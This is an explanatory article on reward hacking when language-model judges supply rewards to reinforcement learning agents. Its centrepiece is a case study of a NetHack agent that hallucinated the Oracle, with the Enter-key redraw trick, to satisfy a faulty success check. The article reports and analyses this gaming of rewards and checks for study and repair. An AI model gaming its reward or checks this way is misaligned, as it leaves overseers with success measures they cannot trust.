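# How reinforcement learning agents exploit rewards given by language models

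## How a language model's judgement becomes a reward, and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. For example, a robot arm might have to learn to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It starts with more or less random movements. After each attempt, a program returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the arm's controller to make the movements that preceded a high reward more likely and those that preceded a low one less likely. After thousands of attempts, the arm opens the drawer, provided the reward was a good guide to whether the drawer had opened. Researchers call the system being trained the agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. In practice, people use "agent" and "policy" almost interchangeably.

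In a simulator, designers can calculate the reward from the software's own data. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted an attempt as a success once the middle drawer had moved at least 54 mm. A real robot with a camera has no such measurement, and some goals have none even in simulation. The standard simulated humanoid is rewarded for standing up using a formula based on the height of its centre of mass, but *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) had no formula for kneeling or for the lotus position. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a negotiating agent whose user would like it to be "versatile", which is easier to ask for than to write as code. People could grade every attempt by hand, but a single training run in the drawer experiment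 took 5,040 attempts.

A large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, can read a description of an attempt and answer a question about it. A vision-language model can do the same with images or video. Kwon and colleagues introduced the idea of using a language model's answers as the reward. A model used this way is called the judge. Judges now also help train language models. In their survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the practice spreading from mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where it usually can't.

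### Four ways to turn a judgement into a number

The simplest way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it whether the agent did what the user wanted. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a prompt containing a description of the task, a statement or a few examples of what the user wanted, a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the user's wish. One hand-written program produced the text account, and another turned GPT-3's answer into a 1 or a 0. A model can also give a grade, such as the scores out of 5 for robot videos in *RoboReward* (2026). Designers can also use the probability the model gives to an answer. In *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, a vision-language model watched 16 frames of each attempt, but when asked for a plain yes or no, it said yes to too many failed attempts. The researchers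 instead counted a success only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which cut the number of failures it passed.

Comparisons are a second source of reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, worked with NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short text message on 10 to 20% of its screens. They treated the messages as captions, short texts describing what has happened, and asked the language model Llama 2 which of two it preferred, with "neither" as a permitted answer. Then they trained a much smaller network, a reward model, to give each message *a* a score *r(a)* such that the probability of preferring *a* to *b* came out as

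e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The language model was not used after that. The agent played the game and received the small network's scores as rewards, with two corrections. Messages that scored below a threshold gave no reward, and the reward for a message shrank each time it recurred within an episode. Without the second correction, an agent could keep collecting reward by triggering one high-scoring message repeatedly.

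The third method bases the reward on how closely the agent's situation matches a goal sentence, without asking the model a question. CLIP, a vision-language model, converts a sentence or an image into a long list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for sentences and images that match. Rocamonde and colleagues converted the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the current picture of the robot into two such lists, treated them as vectors, and used the cosine of the angle between them as the reward. A text description can replace the picture. Klissarov and colleagues describe earlier work by Du and colleagues (2023) that measured the similarity between a goal sentence and a description of what the agent saw. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies matching goal sentences to images as alignment scoring, and asking questions as direct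 prompting.

The last method estimates progress from video. A yes or no at the end of each attempt gives little help to a robot arm that never gets near its target, because every attempt earns zero. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a model that takes the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate, writes out reasoning about what has changed, and gives a number from −100 to 100 for how far along the task is. That number, clipped and rescaled, is the reward at each moment. This guides the agent long before it succeeds, but it also rewards half-finished states. Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models they examined gave moderate scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

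### Exploitation, noise and failure to learn

In each case the number stands in for the goal, and researchers call it the proxy reward. The ground truth is an independent measure of whether the agent did the task, hidden from both the agent and the judge, like the simulator's record of where the drawer is. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge rewards as a success, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts it rewards. A false negative is a success that the judge rejects. Language-model judges tend to give false positives, while hand-written checkers of mathematical answers tend to give false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) draws the same contrast. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6%, while a rule-based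 checker had no false positives but rejected 10.4% of correct answers.

Exploitation, or reward hacking, is learned behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the goal. The agent does not need to intend it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy optimizes the reward the designers implemented, even if they intended something else. Some formal definitions are stricter. The one by Skalse and colleagues, cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), requires true performance to fall.

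To detect exploitation, researchers plot the proxy reward and the ground truth during training and check whether the proxy reward rises while the ground truth stays flat or falls. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot was learning to assemble a nut under a vision-language judge. The judge's rewards climbed, but the robot never completed the task.

A judge that is merely noisy leaves a different trace, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the judge accepts a share *t* of successful attempts and a share *f* of failed ones, and that its mistakes are random, meaning that they depend on nothing about the attempt except whether it succeeded. If the agent really succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, then

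average proxy reward = f + (t − f) × s.

The difference *t − f* is Youden's *J*, a standard measure of how well a test discriminates. While *J* is above zero, the average proxy reward can rise only if *s* rises. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed what this means for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Noise slows learning without changing its direction when *J* is above zero. The agent drifts when *J* is zero, and training makes it worse when *J* is below zero, where the judge accepts failures more often than successes. When they trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

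For example, if a judge accepts 70% of successes and 30% of failures, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the average proxy reward is 0.38. Some weeks later the average has risen to 0.62. If the agent now succeeds 80% of the time, random errors at the same rates fully account for the new average. But if it still succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge still accepts 70% of those successes, the judge must now be accepting 60% of failures. The judge itself hasn't changed, but the agent's failures have shifted towards those that the judge wrongly accepts.

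As Gupta and Joshi point out, a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, which depends on some property of the attempt, such as its format or a keyword, but it cannot learn to trigger a random one. This distinction largely explains why some papers express little concern about errors. In its experiments with artificial noise, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new noise each time a prompt came up, and the paper notes that this does not model persistent blind spots. When *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors, neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted the results of training well.

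Random error can also make a model's performance collapse, so a collapse is not, on its own, evidence of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In the same experiment, a different model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although *J* was 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts only slower learning.

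An agent can also fail to learn. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill with the default abstract graphics. CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place, but it rose too irregularly toward that peak for the agent to follow. With realistic textures and a correction that discounts irrelevant parts of the image, the agent succeeded every time under most settings. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from failure to learn by comparing perceived success, the highest progress the judge reported, with true success. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking, while low values for both indicate that the signal was too flat or too noisy to learn from. Rocamonde and colleagues report only a success rate of zero for the humanoid standing on one leg, which either kind of failure could explain.

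Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the test can miss an exploit that is present from the start, because there may be no rise to see. He also notes that a judge can be too generous by the same amount everywhere and still rank every attempt correctly, so a gap between proxy and truth proves little until it widens. The ground truth is also a measurement, and for the humanoid poses it came from one human rater labelling video. The drawer experiment shows a further problem. When Luo and colleagues trained the arm on the scores of Robometer, a visual reward model for robots, true success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the wrong-drawer rate. Under Robometer the arm was learning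 the task and an exploit at once, and a plot of success alone would not have shown the exploit. The test is therefore enough to show exploitation, but ruling it out requires counting the particular failures that the judge might be rewarding.

### Where the flaw can lie

Most obviously, a reward can be wrong because the judge misread evidence that was good enough. In an example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots, gives full marks to a video whose last frame shows a toy monkey still hanging above the towel it was supposed to end up on.

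The judge can also read its evidence correctly and still give a wrong score because the evidence leaves out what matters, and a more capable judge does little to fix this. In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, GPT-3 received only the hand-written program's description of each episode. The reward model in *Motif* reads only the game's message, so "The door opens." has the same basic score whether the door leads somewhere new or the agent has been through it before. A vision-language judge is limited by the frames it receives. Robometer gets eight per attempt in the drawer experiment, so it misses whatever happens between frames or behind the gripper. Schroeder and colleagues list missed brief events and incomplete views among the recurring causes of wrong progress scores.

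Finally, the flaw may be in the task's own reward rather than in the language model. Designers often use the judge's output as an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that they add to the task's own to guide learning. Hand-written code decides when the agent earns the task reward, and an agent can satisfy that check without doing the task, as a NetHack agent did when it hallucinated the character it was supposed to find.

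Wang and colleagues classify exploits differently, using four levels that range from surface features, such as length and politeness, to tampering with the environment. Their top level includes both rewriting a test and tricks with the camera angle. These two need different repairs, because the camera trick corrupts the description that the judge receives, while the rewritten test is a broken success check.

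### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report, which examines one agent closely, proves that a behaviour can arise and often shows how, but not how common it is. Researchers can also inspect a reward function without training anything, by listing the messages or images that it rewards. This reveals flaws that could be exploited, although no agent would ever reach some of them. Training runs with a hidden ground truth show whether an agent does reach them, and how often for that judge, task and learning method. These runs provide weaker evidence about causes, because a real judge has many flaws at once and the designers chose none of them.

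Controlled experiments deal with this by planting a known flaw and varying it, which makes them less realistic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* uses handwritten error patterns on a relatively simple task, and says that real judges may have several interacting failure modes. Theory can show what must follow from stated assumptions, but it is only as good as those assumptions (the *J* result above needs random errors). Tests of remedies change the judge, its evidence or the training, and then train again. If exploitation disappears while true success holds up, the remedy worked in that setting, and the result is also decent evidence about where the flaw was. It is much weaker evidence that a stronger agent or a longer run would not find another flaw.

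## A case report: the NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

In the Oracle task in NetHack, an agent must find a character who lives several floors down in a dungeon. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues reported that their agent completed the task in about 30% of attempts. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first floor. It had learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and then wait beside a monster until the monster looked like the character.

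### The game and the task

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game, first released in 1987, that draws its world in text characters. The player's character is an @, and other symbols stand for monsters, objects and walls. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Researchers train agents through the NetHack Learning Environment, software that passes the screen to the agent, sends the agent's key presses to the game, and calculates a reward for the chosen task.

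Wins in NetHack are so rare that a reward for winning would teach an agent nothing, so researchers usually reward the game's score instead. But an agent can score well without making progress. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, describes a 2021 competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early floors and killed monsters there.

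The Oracle task has a more specific goal, which is to reach the Oracle, a unique human character who never moves (NetHack Wiki, *Oracle (monster)*). She sells hints about the game from her home, which is always somewhere on floors 5 to 9 (NetHack Wiki, *Oracle (level)*). The environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent reaches her and nothing otherwise. An agent that starts by pressing keys more or less at random would have to survive at least four descents before it received any reward.

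A short hand-written check decides whether the agent has reached the Oracle. It marks the task complete if the game's screen shows the Oracle's symbol on any square around the agent. The check doesn't use the floor number or the game's internal record of which creature is actually on the square.

### The reward the agent trained on

Klissarov and colleagues added the intrinsic reward built from Llama 2's preferences among game messages, to give the agent something to learn from before it found the Oracle. They used the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, to compare half a million pairs of messages. They prompted it to prefer agents that maximize the game's score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The prompt did not mention the Oracle. The messages came from games that earlier agents had played, so Llama 2 never judged anything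 the new agent did.

The agent then trained on a weighted sum:

total reward = 0.1 × intrinsic reward + 10 × task reward.

Klissarov and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that they weighted the task reward heavily to encourage the agent to reach the goal. They rescaled the message scores so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. A message with that score adds 0.1 to the total reward the first time it appears in a game, and less each time it recurs. Completing the task adds 500, so the agent would have to trigger 5,000 different messages of that quality to earn as much. If an agent stumbles on any way of satisfying the check, legitimate or not, the learning algorithm therefore pushes it very strongly to repeat it.

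### What the agent learned to do

The agent stays alive on the first floor, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, one of several hundred kinds of monster in the game. Each dungeon is different, so the agent cannot learn where to find a yellow mold. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate. While the effect lasts, the game draws monsters as other monsters chosen at random, so a jackal might look like a Yeti.

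The agent then seeks out another monster. Normally it would attack, but while hallucinating it stays beside the monster without fighting, even if the monster attacks, because a dead monster can't turn into anything else. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the game eventually draws the monster as the Oracle. The check then finds the Oracle's symbol on a neighbouring square, and the environment gives the agent the reward.

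The agent's switch from fighting to waiting is good evidence that training had fitted its behaviour to the check. An agent that just had a habit of eating corpses would sometimes hallucinate too, but it would have no reason to stop fighting while hallucinating.

The researchers could not have detected the exploit from the success rate, because the same check determined both the success rate and the task reward, so the two were bound to rise together. Klissarov and colleagues found the exploit by inspecting the agent's play. Recording the deepest floor reached in each successful game would also have exposed it, since the Oracle is never on the first floor.

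### What each reward contributed

The agent learned to hallucinate the Oracle only when it trained on the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. Klissarov and colleagues note in a plain-language account of the work that the agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle, real or hallucinated. It earned zero in every game, so it had nothing to learn from. An agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone never completed the task either, but it learned to play. In the researchers' comparisons on the ordinary score task, agents with this reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than agents trained on the score.

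The size of the effect is a little uncertain. The figure of about 30% is an average over 10 training runs, and the researchers published the training curves. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the story in 2026, give 40% and put the Oracle on floors 4 to 9, without explaining either difference. They mark the story in their list of sources as new to their collection rather than taken from the public record, so the higher figure could have come from the original researchers. The 30% figure is better documented, and the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

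Klissarov and colleagues also tried several established methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. They then tried their own method without the language model, giving every message a score of 1 instead, and that failed too. So Llama 2's preferences among the messages mattered, and it wasn't enough to reward the agent for making things happen in the game.

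The intrinsic reward probably taught the agent some of the skills the exploit required, since surviving thousands of turns and killing a mold are both part of careful, successful play. The messages that scored highly also included prompts offering the agent a corpse to eat. Nothing in the published description suggests that the intrinsic reward directly rewarded hallucinating. It probably brought the agent close enough to the exploit to find it by chance, and the 500 points then reinforced it. This is an inference from the runs, because the researchers did not remove individual messages from the reward to see which ones the exploit needed.

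Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the game slightly by adding an action that eats a carried item at random. The standard environment has an "eat" command, but an agent cannot use it on most of the food it carries. The exploit involves eating a mold's corpse, but the agent does this where it killed the mold, without carrying the corpse. The new action therefore seems more likely to have helped with the long wait beforehand, since a character that stays on the first floor for thousands of turns needs to avoid starving. The paper reports no run without the new action, so its effect is unknown.

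Dharna and colleagues suggest that earlier methods missed the exploit because they explored less effectively, and that the language model's reward made the agent better at searching. The comparisons above fit this explanation, as does an experiment with model size. When smaller versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, supplied the preferences, agents completed the Oracle task much less consistently than with the 70-billion version. Klissarov and colleagues present this as evidence that the method benefits from larger models. But with this prompt, agents mostly completed the task by hallucinating the Oracle, so the larger model plausibly led to more exploitation, though the researchers don't describe how agents trained with the smaller models played.

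### Whose reward was wrong

The false positives came from the hand-written check, which accepted a picture of the Oracle as the Oracle. The agent did not fool Llama 2, which was only asked which of two game messages looked better, not whether the agent had found the Oracle.

A more accurate language model would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the task's own check. It might even have made the agent better at reaching the fault. The case is still relevant to language-model rewards because designers add such a reward when an agent is too incompetent to succeed without it. An incompetent agent also can't find most of the faults in the task's own reward, so those faults do no visible harm until the designer adds the language model's reward.

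### Can an agent hallucinate the Oracle that often?

After the paper came out, an experienced NetHack player objected that 30% was implausibly high. The game has roughly 384 kinds of monster. If a hallucinated monster takes a new random form each turn, with every kind equally likely, the chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − 1/384)^n.

For *n* = 137 this comes to 0.30. So the agent would need to spend about 137 turns next to a monster without fighting back, and a weak character on the first floor would rarely survive that. A pet wouldn't attack, but pets move faster than the player and wander off.

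The objection is stronger than this, because the 30% success rate covers all games, including those in which the agent died early or never met a yellow mold. The hallucination lasts about 200 turns, and with *n* = 200 the formula gives a success probability of 0.41. Even if the agent spent all of those turns beside a monster, it would have to hallucinate in nearly three quarters of its games to succeed in 30% overall.

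The Oracle appears on the screen as an @, and so do dozens of other human characters. If the check looked only for an @, the agent could pass it by standing beside a shopkeeper a floor or two down, without hallucinating, though a few turns of hallucination would also be enough. The environment records each square both as a character and as a glyph, a number that distinguishes monsters which share a character. The check looks for the Oracle's own glyph, so a shopkeeper doesn't pass. But the glyph describes what the game is drawing, so when the game draws a hallucinated jackal as the Oracle, the environment records the Oracle's glyph.

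The odds per draw really are low, but one of the two lead authors looked into the agent's behaviour again and replied that it had found a way to get more draws. Pressing Enter makes the game redraw the hallucinated monsters without letting any game time pass. The agent can therefore stand next to a monster and press Enter repeatedly without giving the monster a turn to attack. The 137 draws then take 137 key presses and no turns, and the chance reaches 90% at about 880 presses. Since draws are so easy to get, the agent's main limit is probably the earlier part of the plan, especially finding a yellow mold.

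The paper's description leaves out the Enter key and treats the agent's survival of the encounter as a matter of luck. The evidence for the key is the author's later reply, and there is no published count of how often the agents used it. But it explains the numbers, and I can't see another explanation that does so without changing the check. It also means that the exploit combined a check that relied on the screen with a game that let the agent change the screen without using a turn.

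### Does "misalignment by composition" describe it?

Klissarov and colleagues call the general phenomenon "misalignment by composition". They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimizes a combination of rewards, even though optimizing each one alone leads to aligned behaviour. They suspect it could also affect chatbots, whose developers often combine several rewards.

Rewards can go wrong in this way. Suppose an agent has three possible behaviours and two rewards, and only the third behaviour is harmful.

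| Behaviour | Reward A | Reward B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Also acceptable | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An agent behaves acceptably when it maximizes A or B alone, but maximizing their sum leads to harmful behaviour. This can happen even if neither reward contains a mistake about that behaviour.

The NetHack rewards don't have this structure. The task reward is 50 whether the agent finds the Oracle or hallucinates her, so it was faulty before anyone added anything to it. A capable enough agent with only the task reward would have no reason to prefer the long and dangerous route to the real Oracle. The agent that trained on the task reward alone avoided the exploit because it had learned nothing, so this doesn't seem to count as aligned behaviour.

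The other half of the definition holds up better, though only as a matter of degree. Part of the researchers' evidence that the intrinsic reward produces aligned play is how agents treat the pet that accompanies them. Agents trained on the game's score killed it in 99.4% of games, since this earns points. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone killed it in 33.4%, which is a large improvement but still about a third of games.

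A fault in the check caused the exploit, and adding the intrinsic reward made that fault reachable. The name suggests that the combination was the cause, and a designer who believed this might start adjusting the weights. Still, the definition is about what agents do after training, and it describes the three runs correctly. It also gives a useful warning, because someone who tested each reward by training an agent on it alone would have seen no exploit in either case and might have concluded that the sum was safe.

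### Repairing the check

Klissarov and colleagues tested the obvious fix in a variant called oracle-sober, where the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. With the same combination of intrinsic and task reward, the agent still completed the task in some games, though less often than before. With the intrinsic reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods.

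This is the best evidence against blaming the combination, because the researchers kept the combination and removed the exploit by changing one condition in the check. The result also supports part of the original claim. The 30% was not evidence that the agent could reach the Oracle, but the non-zero rate on oracle-sober suggests that the method can sometimes teach an agent to reach it. The researchers thought a prompt mentioning the task would help further, since the dungeon has two branches going down and the Oracle is in only one of them.

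They call the variant "un-hackable", which claims more than they showed. The new condition rules out hallucination, and they report no other exploit, but that doesn't show that a stronger agent couldn't find one. The original check had also looked sound until an agent got far enough to break it.

### Changing the prompt instead

The exploit also disappeared when the researchers left the check unchanged and reworded the prompt. They still asked Llama 2 for much the same judgement, with the same instruction to favour a high score, but they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. With the rewards from this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

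The rewording changed some of Llama 2's preferences, and therefore the message scores and what the agent learned to do early in training. Once an agent can descend reliably, it may find the real Oracle before it discovers the trick with the mold, though this is a guess, as the paper doesn't trace which preferences made the difference. The same rewording had no significant effect on performance in the ordinary score task. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the Oracle task is more sensitive because it has a much narrower definition of success, whereas many styles of play can earn a good score.

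In a similar case from Minecraft, an agent's starting behaviour determined whether it learned to exploit a faulty reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that first learned to imitate human players from video and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. It could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, and the reward counted this as success. Another agent, which started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, didn't learn to exploit the same faulty reward. The researchers hypothesised that this was because it already had a strong tendency to craft basic items properly.

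Even with the reworded prompt, the check would have rewarded any agent that hallucinated the Oracle, so the rewording is not a remedy. Nobody could have known in advance that the new wording was safer. This is rather worrying for someone testing the system, because if Klissarov and colleagues had happened to write the second prompt first, they would have watched an agent walk down to the Oracle and had little reason to suspect the check.

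### How far one case reaches

The NetHack agent shows that training can produce a long and improbable way of earning a faulty reward. How this happened is unusually clear. The researchers changed the rewards, the prompt and the check separately and could see what each change did, which is rare in anecdotes about reward hacking.

We can learn very little from this case about how often agents trained with language-model rewards do something similar. The 30% is the share of games in which these particular agents triggered one check. Klissarov and colleagues report this kind of exploit on one of their five main tasks, under one of the two prompts they compared. They chose the tasks to measure performance and did not search each one systematically for faults, so one in five is not an estimate of how often such exploits occur.

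Collecting more stories wouldn't show how often agents exploit these rewards. Dharna and colleagues gathered theirs by asking researchers for occasions on which an AI system had surprised its creators. That is a sensible way to find exploits, but it would leave out an agent that walked down to floor 6 and found the Oracle as intended.

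## Inspecting the reward: game messages and captions that pay without progress

The agent that hallucinated the Oracle exploited the task's own success check. But the reward built from Llama 2's preferences had flaws too, and the simplest way to find them is to inspect the reward. A reward function that takes text as input can score any text, so its designers can run it on the messages a game has shown and see which score highest. They can also write a false description of what the agent did and check that it scores low. Only a training run can show whether an agent would exploit the flaws they find.

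### What the NetHack reward model prefers

Klissarov and colleagues used their trained reward model to rank a held-out set of game messages, and published the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Below are some of the messages near the top, with what an agent has to do to see them.

| Message | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| "You descend the stairs." | Going down a floor |
| "You find a hidden door." | Searching beside one |
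| "The door opens." | Opening a closed door |
| "You see here a runed dagger." | Stepping onto the dagger's square |
| "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" | Pressing the eat key while standing on the corpse |
| "It's a wall." | Walking into a wall |

Most of the list makes sense. Opening a door isn't progress in itself, but it usually comes shortly before progress, and a reward for it saves the agent from learning by trial and error that doors lead to new places. Klissarov and colleagues think this is one reason their agents learned so well. But the agent is then rewarded for a sign of progress, which it may be able to produce without making any progress.

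The message "It's a wall." isn't even a sign of progress. The paper gives bumping into a wall as an example of a neutral event and doesn't explain the high score. Llama 2 may have preferred the message in some comparisons, or the small network trained on those comparisons may have generalized badly. That network processes messages character by character, so a message could score well because its spelling resembles that of other high-scoring messages.

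Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, and they warn that this may have made the reward worse. NetHack often joins the events of one turn into a single line, so preferring longer messages partly means preferring turns in which more happens, good or bad. The bias has limits, since "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." is fairly long but ranked near the bottom.

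Some of Llama 2's reasoning was also wrong. In one published comparison, it had to choose between "It's solid stone." and a message about a staircase up with an orcish helmet lying on it. It chose the staircase message, with the explanation that a staircase up suggests the possibility of descending deeper into the dungeon. A staircase up leads the other way, and every game of NetHack begins on one. The choice is still defensible because the helmet could be useful, but the faulty explanation is a reason to be less confident in the model's preferences.

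In another comparison, Llama 2 reasonably picked neither "It's solid stone." nor an empty message. According to its answer, the player's surroundings, inventory and current floor would help in evaluating progress, but the reward model receives none of these.

### Messages the agent can trigger at will

A message is a weak point if the agent can trigger it repeatedly with little effort. An agent can get "The door opens." twice from the same door only if something closes the door in between, but a wall is always there to walk into. The corpse prompt may be even easier to trigger, since it appears before any game time passes, so an agent could presumably decline, press the key again and get the same message. These exploits are inferences from the ranking and the rules of the game. Klissarov and colleagues don't describe any agent that walked into walls or repeatedly declined to eat rats.

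The reward formula helps to explain why. If *r(m)* is the reward model's score for message *m*, the agent receives

r(m) / N³ if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise.

*N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this one. The threshold ε is the median score. The agent therefore receives the full score the first time a message appears, 1/8 of it the second time, 1/27 the third and 1/64 the fourth. These multipliers never add up to more than about 1.202, so an agent that spends an entire game walking into walls gets only about a fifth more reward from the message than an agent that does it once.

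The exponent of 3 is stricter than necessary for this purpose. The figures below give the total reward for a thousand appearances of one message under different exponents, as a multiple of the reward for the first appearance.

| Exponent | Total after 1,000 appearances |
|---|---|
| 0 (no discount) | 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.20 |

When Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent on the ordinary score task, performance was good across a wide range of values but broke down at zero. The agents got caught in endless loops, pursuing weapons and armour. The reward encouraged them to interact with these items, which is standard strategy in NetHack, but the task's action set includes no way to use them.

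This is the best evidence in the paper that agents can get stuck on the message reward itself. The looping looks like exploitation, but the paper describes it in only a few sentences, without identifying the messages or giving the amount of reward the agents collected.

The discount leaves some gaps. It applies to each message separately, so "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" both earn the full reward, as do "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "$ - 3 gold pieces." This is mostly harmless, because the agent needs a new monster or more gold to get the new message. It would be more serious if the agent could easily vary the text, since it could then earn the full reward repeatedly. The counts also reset with every game.

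Messages about kicking the kitten correctly scored near the bottom, but the threshold turns very low scores into zero, the same reward as for a screen with no message. Klissarov and colleagues accepted this loss of information in exchange for less noise. The loss may partly explain why agents trained only on this reward still killed their pet in a third of games, though nobody tested that.

### How the prompt changes the ranking

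A designer can also rewrite the prompt to change which messages the agent is rewarded for. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three prompts, which asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that collected gold, went down the dungeon or engaged in combat, respectively. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game, the gold agent collected 106% more gold, the descending agent made 17% more descents, and the combat agent killed 150% more monsters.

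The researchers then listed the messages that had risen furthest in each ranking. For the combat prompt, these included "Really attack the little dog?", a confirmation message the game shows before the player hits a pet. Messages about attacking pets had ranked among the lowest with the default prompt. The combat prompt ruled out collecting gold and going downstairs but made no exception for pets, so Llama 2's preferences were a reasonable interpretation of a carelessly written prompt.

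Klissarov and colleagues report that the reward model began to encourage attacks on the pet, but they don't report that the agent attacked it more often. They measured this agent by the number of monsters it killed. The agent also sees the question before it answers, so it could collect the reward and then answer no.

The list for the descending agent includes "In what direction?", "The door resists!" and "You swap places with your little dog.", none of which mentions stairs. The paper suggests that Llama 2 treated swapping places with the pet as a sign of swift movement. The game shows "In what direction?" to request more input, before the agent has done anything. This agent improved least of the three, which would be consistent with a reward given mostly for things other than descending, but descending may also be harder than collecting gold.

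The same list contains "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." NetHack shows this message at the start of a game if the computer's date falls on a full moon. Rewarding it is plainly a mistake, but an agent can't exploit the reward because it can't change the phase of the moon.

### Learning the reward while the agent plays

In these experiments the ranking was fixed before the agent began to play. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system that learns the reward during play. As the agent explores NetHack, ONI sends some of the game's messages to a separate computer running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the simplest version, the model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. ONI stores the labels in a table and rewards the agent whenever a message labelled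 helpful appears, with smaller rewards for repeats. A second version trains a small network to predict the labels, and a third learns from comparisons, as the earlier method did.

Learning during play removes the need for a collection of messages from earlier agents. If an agent discovers an unusual message that earns a high reward, the judge may also be shown that message, but without the thousand earlier appearances that made it suspicious. In the simplest version, the model's label then stays in the table. So learning during play helps with messages that nobody anticipated, but it does little about unhelpful messages that sound helpful.

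In the main results, the version with the small network matched the earlier method on every task except the Oracle, and no message-seeking exploit appears in those results. The researchers also trained agents on the message reward alone and measured their experience level, dungeon depth, gold and number of places visited. The small-network version beat the earlier method on three of these four measures. An agent that spent its games collecting easy messages would probably have done badly on all four, so large-scale exploitation is unlikely. Small-scale exploitation could easily go unnoticed, because none of the measures counts messages.

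The Oracle results are harder to use because a success could be a real visit to the Oracle or a hallucinated one. Zheng and colleagues knew that earlier agents had exploited the task's check, but kept the task for completeness.

### Why similar sentences can describe different outcomes

Other methods reward the agent when a caption of what it has just done is similar enough to a goal sentence, rather than judging whether a message sounds helpful. But two sentences can be about nearly the same things and describe very different outcomes.

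For comparison with ONI, Zheng and colleagues built a simple similarity reward that represents a sentence by its words and ignores their order. They gave it two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". In this short form, the goals contain the same seven words, so a method that ignores order can't tell them apart. The agents trained on the two goals collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters. When ONI used a language model to judge messages against the same goals, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

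The low-compute reward had come close to ONI or matched it on the standard NetHack tasks, because those tasks didn't depend on the distinctions it missed. It also failed completely without a discount for repeated messages, although it was calculated quite differently from the reward that had led to the endless loops.

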